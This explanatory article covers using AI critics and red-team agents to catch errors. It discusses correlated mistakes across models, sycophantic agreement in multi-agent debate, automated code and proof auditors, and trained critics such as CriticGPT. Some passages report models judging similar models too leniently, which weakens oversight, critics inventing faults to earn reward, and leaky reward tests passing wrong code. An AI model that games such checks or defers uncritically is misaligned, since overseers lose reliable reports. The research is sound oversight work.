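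The process in its final form works like this:

1. Several agents search different parts of the target. For each suspected defect, they must also explain why it might be harmless.
2. One agent argues that the defect is real, while two others try to refute it. The two see only the claim, not the argument for it.
3. Two agents argue for the claim and three against. One opponent sees everything so far, another sees only the claim, and a third, from a stronger model, gets a selective summary.
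4. The claim faces a practical test, and agents reassess its severity.
5. A critic from another model family receives a short summary and makes its own assessment.

A claim passes the second step only if its advocate makes a plausible case and no opponent refutes it with evidence from the code. If the last critic refutes just part of a claim, the claim goes back for repair. A person reviews the claims that survive and can overrule the agents.

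Agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected defects. In the two projects that used the settled process from the start, they rejected 25 of 30. Outsiders accepted many of the rest as real, and the campaign led to the official cataloguing of four security flaws and a correction to the C++ standard, among other results. Agarwal spent about $250 on a model subscription, plus his own labour.

The rejection rate shows how strict the process was, but not how accurate, because Agarwal did not measure how many real defects the agents rejected. They rejected at least one. The reviewers were unanimous because they thought it could not cause trouble under realistic conditions. It still became one of the four catalogued flaws because Agarwal overruled them and another agent, assigned to look for such conditions, found them.

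The opposite mistake had happened earlier, while the process was still being developed. Agarwal had deployed more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and they endorsed a serious flaw that did not exist. All ten of the dedicated reviewers among them, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, confirmed it.

Then a separate instance with a fresh context built the software and ran three test cases. If the flaw were real, two of the results should have differed, but they were identical. The agents had all accepted the same mistaken assumption about how the program would behave, and further reading of the code had only strengthened their agreement.

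Agarwal responded by requiring the practical test before anyone reports a security flaw. He also began turning mistakes into written rules. There are 56, and about 30 of them carried over to a similar library. The rules resemble PreFlect's list of past errors, except that a person wrote them down as the lessons came up and nobody tested their effect separately.

Agarwal never removed one component of the process to see what changed, and he was learning as he went, so the later successes may owe as much to his experience as to the reviewers. The OpenSSL episode is still strong evidence that ordering reviewers to reject a claim does not guarantee that any of them will find the reason to reject it. Running the test, as the loop above does, would have ended the argument at the first objection, provided that somebody had written down which result would prove the claim wrong.

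### A devil's advocate for a group of people

A red-team agent can also work in a group where people make the decision. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, ran a randomised experiment with groups that received a recommendation from an AI system. A chatbot then argued either against that recommendation or against the group's majority view. Only some versions of the chatbot could answer people's replies.

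The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the AI's recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is a better measure than whether people became more doubtful. The devil's advocate usually did not make the task feel much more demanding, and people rated the versions that could reply as more collaborative and of higher quality. These ratings of how the discussion felt don't measure whether the group chose well.

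The result looks more hopeful than Nemeth's experiments with human devil's advocates, but Nemeth's advocates opposed opinions that people already held. People may find it easier to hear criticism of a machine's recommendation, because they have less invested in it. If the office manager were opening the café with a partner, the agent might help more by attacking the assistant's advice before the two had settled on a view.

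## Why several agents can share one error

The ten reviewers that confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL had all accepted the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement did not amount to ten separate pieces of evidence. Critics can come to agree on an error in two ways. They may make the same mistake separately, because their models learned from similar data or because the plan misleads them all. Or they may start with different views and give way to one another as they talk. A different model might avoid some of the mistakes that critics make separately, and keeping the critics apart stops them from giving way to one another.

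### Three critics and one missed fault

In an invented example, three critics review business plans, and each misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If their misses always coincide, the chance is 20%, the same as with one critic.

Real critics probably fall somewhere in between. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes this with a model in which some problems defeat everyone and the rest defeat each critic independently:

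chance that all miss = s + (1 − s) × q^m

Here s is the share of faults that every critic misses, q is each critic's chance of missing any other fault, and m is the number of critics. If s is 10% and q is about 11%, each critic still misses 20% of faults overall.

| Invented critics, each missing 20% of faults | All 3 miss | All 10 miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
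| Half of each critic's misses are shared by all | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Misses always coincide | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, going from three critics to ten makes almost no difference. Some faults may be missed by every critic because the plan leaves out the information needed to spot them. If the council is about to close the office manager's street for a year of roadworks and her plan doesn't mention it, ten critics reading the plan will probably all miss the problem, even if the critics come from different companies.

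### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the study also found that models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, and that more accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them.

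Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found mistakes becoming more alike as models improved. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right, so their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

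A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than the small model on a multiple-choice version of the test. A critic may therefore judge a plan too leniently because it would have made the same mistakes.

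Newer measurements give a similar picture. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The study converts the average correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answers came from majority votes among 100 people, and some of those votes were close, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible.

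Even these correlations can understate the problem, because they describe pairs. Chen found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when the models could choose from a list of answers, but every model failed ten of them without the list. Asking for the faults in a plan is more like the version without a list.

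### Whether a different model helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models in pairs to see how often both accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. (These verdicts came from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance was slightly higher across families.) The formula for two critics explains why the gain is so small:

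chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the critics' individual miss rates. Making each critic slightly more accurate can reduce the chance that both miss a fault by more than making their errors less correlated does. Suppose two critics each miss 30% of faults (an invented figure). With a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both miss is 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 cuts that chance to 14.5%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each critic's miss rate to 25% cuts it to 13.0%.

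A test of actual reviewing gives more encouraging results. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and their 150 planted errors from the fresh-session experiment. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance, so much of the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. The language mismatch in the earlier experiment may also have lowered Claude's scores here. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

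A second model also adds false alarms. About 9% of the outside models' unmatched reports seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and in most of these, the model reported a real tool or feature as nonexistent.

Chen more directly separated the effect of using different models from the effect of their quality. Combining three unequal models by majority vote usually did worse than using the best one alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. When the models were about equally good, three different ones beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points on one hard test. On another, the advantage was smaller and could have been chance. Someone choosing a second critic should therefore first check that it is about as good as the one they have.

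You can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models a claim and its opposite separately. If two models accept both statements, they are both wrong about one of them. The office manager could ask two assistants whether her street can supply 144 customers a day and whether it cannot, using a new conversation for each question. If both assistants say yes to both questions, she can learn nothing about the street from their agreement. The check fails when both consistently give the same wrong answer, which is also when they sound most convincing.

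### Agents that give way to one another

Agents that start with different answers can converge on a wrong one once they talk. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match another debater's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished argument without checking it.

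The researchers wrote eight personalities, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even at the expense of accuracy. They gave these to Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B and tried the possible pairings in five-round debates. Two peacemakers generally did badly. The best pairings usually combined a more agreeable debater with a more combative one, perhaps because a debate can fix an error only if someone accepts the correction. When Qwen debated Llama on everyday knowledge questions, however, two troublemakers did best.

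The choice of personalities made only a modest difference. In that exceptional case, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, compared with 81.0% when neither model had a set personality. Qwen answering alone scored 85.5%. Adding a judge to the ordinary debate raised accuracy to 86.5%, and making the judge more or less agreeable hardly mattered. For a red-team workflow, these results support adding a separate judge more than making the critic particularly aggressive.

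*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether debate between copies of one model is worthwhile. Ten copies answered each question and revised their answers over two further rounds, either after reading the other nine copies' answers and reasoning or without seeing them. The group's final answer was the most common one.

| Test and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: revising alone | Tokens: debate | Tokens: revising alone |
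|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Science and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Science and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

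Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens and never scored higher, though Llama's differences could be chance. Qwen's copies scored 63.2% when they instead read reasoning about unrelated maths problems, which was higher than when they read relevant arguments. In the worst case, Ministral's copies abandoned a correct maths answer 70% of the time after reading the others' answers. At least one copy finished with the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the vote selected it on only 21%.

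The experiment used small models with no assigned roles, so it doesn't test a red-team agent. But it is good evidence against expecting useful criticism just from putting copies of a model into a discussion.

### Persuasion and conformity

An agent might change its answer after a debate because it conformed, because it saw a good argument, or for some other reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases using five copies of GPT-4o. Whenever the copies disagreed on a question, each one reconsidered its original answer in three separate conversations: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The paper counted a change as conformity if a copy kept its answer when alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing the answers without the reasoning.

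| When the copy changed its answer | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| After seeing only the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Copies changed their answers in 37% of cases with nothing to influence them, so without this comparison, much of that instability would look like conformity. Conformity also corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. Sharing reasons did slightly more harm than good in the cases where only the reasons changed the answer, although these cases may have been harder. Across all the questions, sharing reasons gave the same majority-vote accuracy as reconsidering alone (77.35%) but used 57% more tokens.

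A bad argument can persuade a model to adopt a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which models were easy to sway, told the model its earlier answer was the correct one, and showed it a peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78% when the peer added generic text that did not solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were harder to sway, but the false argument also worked best on them.

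A model's explanation of why it changed its mind does little to distinguish these cases. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by making them answer right after they read the other agents' messages, before they wrote any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes that followed debate had already occurred at that point, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. The reasoning in the messages still influenced Qwen about twice as much as the bare answers did. The agent was therefore responding to arguments, but it often wrote its own explanation after it had made its decision.

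Batra and colleagues also found that debate among three agents raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less over a simple vote on their initial answers. It made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when agents reconsidered alone. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them with the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that never saw each other's answers.

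### Handling the red-team agent's objections

The red-team agent in the loop described earlier does not see the proposer's reasoning. It also should not see another critic's review until it has written down its own objections. If the office manager uses two assistants as critics, she should give each the plan in a separate conversation and compare their lists herself. This keeps one from copying the other, but both may still make the same mistake, so an objection that appears on both lists is weaker confirmation than it seems.

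The final report should also keep objections raised by only one critic. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A lone correct critic may also fail to persuade the others in discussion. When Hao and colleagues gave an agent one correct peer and three wrong ones, its accuracy was 14%, compared with 61% when two of the four peers were correct. On the trivia questions described earlier, a lone dissenter helped even though it was wrong, but it was opposing only one user's mistaken belief.

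Keeping every objection also keeps the false alarms. The adjudicator can mark an objection as answered and move it down the list without deleting it, and can merge duplicates without treating them as extra evidence.

The red-team agent should be able to concede, or it will keep defending its false alarms. It should concede only when the proposer replies with a fact that somebody can check, and that fact should be recorded beside the original objection. This rule is better than telling the agent to stand firm. When Hao and colleagues instructed the agents most likely to switch to be more independent, both harmful and helpful switches became less common, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

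An agent's past record could help the adjudicator decide whom to believe. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had a small model assess two peers from their earlier answers before it saw their current ones. This raised its accuracy on a set of coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7%. The record was unusually informative in this test because one peer was always right and the other always wrong. A record doesn't help when all the peers are wrong. A version of the model trained to use its peers' answers solved 73.0% of maths problems when one peer was right, but only 5.4% when both were wrong. A version trained without peers solved 64.9%.

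Suppose one of the office manager's critics objects that she has no evidence of 144 customers a day, then withdraws the objection because the proposer argues that a lively social media account will attract them. She can see that nobody has counted any customers if the report includes the objection and the reason for withdrawing it, but not if it contains only the agreed conclusions.

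## Tests, sources and trained critics

An objection becomes evidence when it leads to a check that could have proved it wrong. The objection that nobody had counted the office manager's customers was worth keeping because somebody could count them. Her critics could have debated it for ten more rounds without learning anything about the street.

The right check depends on the claim. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty file, someone can run the program on one. A calculator can settle a claim about monthly costs. Checking a claim about planning rules requires the rules themselves, with the passage quoted and the date noted. If only the user knows a fact, such as whether a partner's salary would cover a bad year, the critic should ask, because an objection based on a guess is no more reliable than the guess.

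Changing the plan can also test an objection. *CIVER* (2026) does this for code reviews. It changes the program and learns to distinguish repairs aimed at the reported fault from unrelated edits. The office manager could do something similar if a critic blamed the rent for her café's losses. Even with no rent, she would need about 106 customers a day to break even, so the rent alone would not explain a loss at 80.

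### Revising with and without outside help

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of self-correction on questions about facts, maths and programming. It tested one method, Reflexion, with and without outside tools such as web search. The table gives Reflexion's average accuracy across several models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Test | No correction | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
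|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.0% | 63.9% | 82.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 75.1% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

The comparison exaggerates the value of tools because Reflexion was designed to use them. Tie and colleagues suspect that weaker models got stuck on wrong answers without tools. Other methods did well with no outside help. On a set of very hard science questions, one of them, Self-Refine, gained 22.1 percentage points, while RARR, which looks up sources, gained 18.3.

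With CoVe, in which the model checks its own draft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. With RARR, it corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If those rates held, the earlier formula for revision implies that CoVe would do net harm when more than about 84% of first answers were right, and RARR when more than about 91% were.

Sources can mislead too. Tie and colleagues sorted the failures of self-correction on two of the tests and attributed 22% of them to outdated or incorrect retrieved evidence.

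External feedback also covers only what the check detects when it runs, so the agents in the simulated kitchen could get a response to every action and still contaminate the salad. Repeating a check doesn't help if it has a permanent gap. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined the tests that developers use to reward models for writing code, and found that they accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang audited the suspect programs that had earned a reward and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. A bank's mortgage approval has a similar gap, because it doesn't show whether the roof will leak next winter.

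### How much repeated reading finds

A second reading of a piece of work may catch a fault that the first missed. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much repeated readings help. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, then read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests. A program counted as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

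The auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but over those eight readings it also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still added about two points, so returns were diminishing but showed no fixed ceiling. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% of the defective programs and wrongly flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

These figures also depended on which complaints counted as flags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 3.6% in eight readings, with false alarms on 3.3%. When Dong counted minor complaints too, Sonnet caught 59.1% with 34.0% false alarms, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Sonnet had raised many complaints but rated most of them too minor to block. The two models also used different sampling settings, so this isn't a clean comparison of ability.

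Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the critic to look for what the visible tests do not cover, raised the number of flags on 56 defective programs from 10 to 25. It also raised the false alarm rate by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be chance. Dong could not establish that the extra criticism led to more working programs after revision.

Many faults may have been impossible to find by reading alone. The first three model families never flagged 57 of the defective programs. Two models later rated these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the written request did not settle what the program should do. If they are right, the auditor needed to ask the person who wrote the request.

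Dong then tested scientific code, using 81 defective and 150 correct steps from larger research problems.

| What the auditor thought it was checking | Readings | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution to the whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| One step of the problem | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| One step of the problem | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |

The programs were the same under both descriptions. With the first, the auditor sometimes flagged a single step for not solving the whole problem. When the description named the step as the task, false alarms fell by nearly half and sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.7 to 1.0. Some of the remaining false alarms may be correct objections, because outside experts have found faulty tests in this benchmark. The café owner can likewise tell a critic whether it is reviewing the lease or the whole business.

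Dong also compared the auditor, on reports of scientific results, with a fixed-rule program that traced each number to its source. The program caught all 49 reports in which the files disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in every file. The auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer itself. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be error-free, and in eight of those 12 it had found a real mistake Dong had made when preparing the test.

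On data tables, the rules and the auditor together caught 80.0% of the faulty items, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. The rules alone caught 65.7% and the auditor alone 46.4%. The files were small and the faults were planted, but the results are a good reason to combine a calculation with a critic that checks whether the numbers make sense.

### Training a critic on known bugs

The auditors in that study were general-purpose models given instructions. Developers can also train a model to criticise, but they first need a way to tell good criticism from bad. For CriticGPT, OpenAI did this by inserting faults at known locations.

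McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least some of the time. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these ratings to train a critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as it had trained ChatGPT.

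CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But longer lists of problems were more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

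total = predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the edited reviews were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The inserted bugs differed from the mistakes models make on their own, so catching them doesn't guarantee the same success with those mistakes.

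A critic can also be rewarded for proving that a program has a bug, which it does by giving an input that exposes the bug. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model earns 0.3 for calling any program correct, a separate reward for a working counterexample to a buggy one, and nothing for a false accusation. If a counterexample is worth 1, the model should allege a bug only when it has more than a 30% chance of proving it. Half of the training programs are correct, to keep the model from learning to call everything buggy.

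*ReCrit* (2026) instead trains on how answers change after criticism, distinguishing wrong answers that become right from right answers that become wrong. This targets over-revision. Both approaches need a known answer or a test. *ExecuCritic* (2026), whose critic learns from the results of running code, lists the same requirement as a limitation.

### Checking the critic's objections

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language can't be run like a program. Experts can score proofs and train a critic to predict the scores, but Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified a flaw in this method. Their critic, called a verifier, lists a proof's faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward at first depended on how close it came to the expert's score:

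score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

If an expert gives a proof 0.5 because one step lacks a justification, a critic that also gives 0.5 but complains about a nonexistent algebra mistake still gets the full reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the errors a model can exploit matter more for training than the most frequent errors. Inventing faults to justify a correct score is one such exploitable error.

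Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, using experts' ratings of the first one's critiques. It judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The full reward multiplies the two judgements, leaving aside a term for correct formatting:

reward = score reward × quality of the objections

The critic now gets no credit for the invented algebra mistake if the second checker recognises it as false. With this change, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second checker supplied those quality ratings, so the critic may partly have learned what that checker rates highly.

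They also trained the model that writes proofs to assess its own work. Before that, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Under the new reward, a worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately and 0 if the model claims it is correct. A correct proof, accurately assessed, scores 1.

Later work supports checking the reasons as well as the verdict. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a critic for university-level proofs, adding one component at a time. Each row below therefore includes the changes in the rows above it.

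| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Also rewarded for sound reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight readings, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Training on mostly flawed proofs made the critic harsher, and adding correct proofs to the training data more than reversed the harm. The test had only 94 proofs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. On a larger set, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts'.

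### Choosing which mistakes to accept

A trained critic still makes mistakes, and its developers have to choose between accepting more wrong answers and rejecting more right ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that builds on DeepSeekMath-V2 and uses a strict critic, which accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements from two models are favourable. On a set of difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Requiring only 14 favourable judgements would have cut wrongful rejections to 59.4% but raised wrongful acceptances to 17.0%.

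The strict rule makes sense because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search, while a wrongly rejected one can still be revised or submitted. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but its own critics and a separate jury of models both put the total at about 32. The extra two points came entirely from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point out of seven, so the strict rule did not remove errors that the models shared.

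OpenAI made the opposite choice for the code reviewer it offers to programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

value = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

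Suppose missing a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a critic's comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20 through distraction and lost trust (invented figures). The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right.

Letting the reviewer read the whole project and run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That is a useful sign, but people sometimes act on bad advice and ignore good advice, and the figure leaves out bugs the reviewer never mentioned. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

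They also use a more sensitive critic when training models to write code, because nobody has to read its false alarms.

### Sorting the risks of a house purchase

Parts of a decision to buy a house can be checked, even though no hidden test can show whether someone should buy it. In this invented example, a nurse wants to buy a $400,000 house. He has an $80,000 deposit and would borrow the rest over 30 years, at 6% interest for the first five years. He takes home $6,000 a month and would spend $3,900 on everything except the mortgage. He asks an assistant how the purchase could go wrong.

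| Failure mode | What could settle it | What a critic can honestly offer |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour has the right to drive across the garden | The property's title records | The relevant passage, or a statement that it hasn't seen the records |
| The foundations need major repairs | A structural inspection | A reason to inspect, without a diagnosis from photographs |
| He can't afford the payments at a higher rate | A calculation | The payment at each rate, with the working |
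| He comes to resent the longer commute | His own priorities | A question, and a suggestion to try the journey at rush hour |
| He has to sell after prices fall | Nothing available today | The size of the loss in a stated scenario, and ways to limit it |

When a document can settle a risk, the critic's main job is to name that document and read it carefully. Two documents that agree prove little if one was copied from the other. Dong's source check similarly passed false numbers that appeared in every file. The seller's description and the estate agent's listing may both describe the roof as new because the seller told the agent it was. An inspection is better evidence, though it covers only what the inspector could reach that day.

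For a house buyer, a false alarm about the foundations costs much less than missing a real problem. If an inspection costs $500 and could save him a $40,000 repair, it is worth paying for even if the critic has only a 2% chance of being right. He should therefore want a more sensitive critic than a programmer would, at least before he signs, although that critic could also waste his time with complaints about minor things like the kitchen tiles.

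The critic can answer narrower questions firmly by calculation. His mortgage payment would be about $1,919 a month, which leaves him $181. If the rate rose to 8% after five years, the payment would be about $2,298, and on his present income he would be short by nearly $200 a month. The critic can't tell him whether the rate will rise that far.

He can check the length of the commute by timing it, but whether a garden is worth an extra hour of travel a day depends on what he wants. The critic can point out that he said evenings with his children were his highest priority and then chose the house furthest from work. It shouldn't conclude that he will regret the move, because he may know that the children would spend every evening in the garden.

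The critic can look up past falls in local house prices and use them to choose a scenario. If prices dropped by 15% and the buyer had to sell after two years, he would get back about $28,000 of his $80,000 deposit, before selling costs. An estimate such as "a 30% chance of a crash" would add nothing unless the critic could explain where the number came from. Even without a forecast, the buyer can consider how likely he is to move within two years, keep more savings in reserve or buy a cheaper house.
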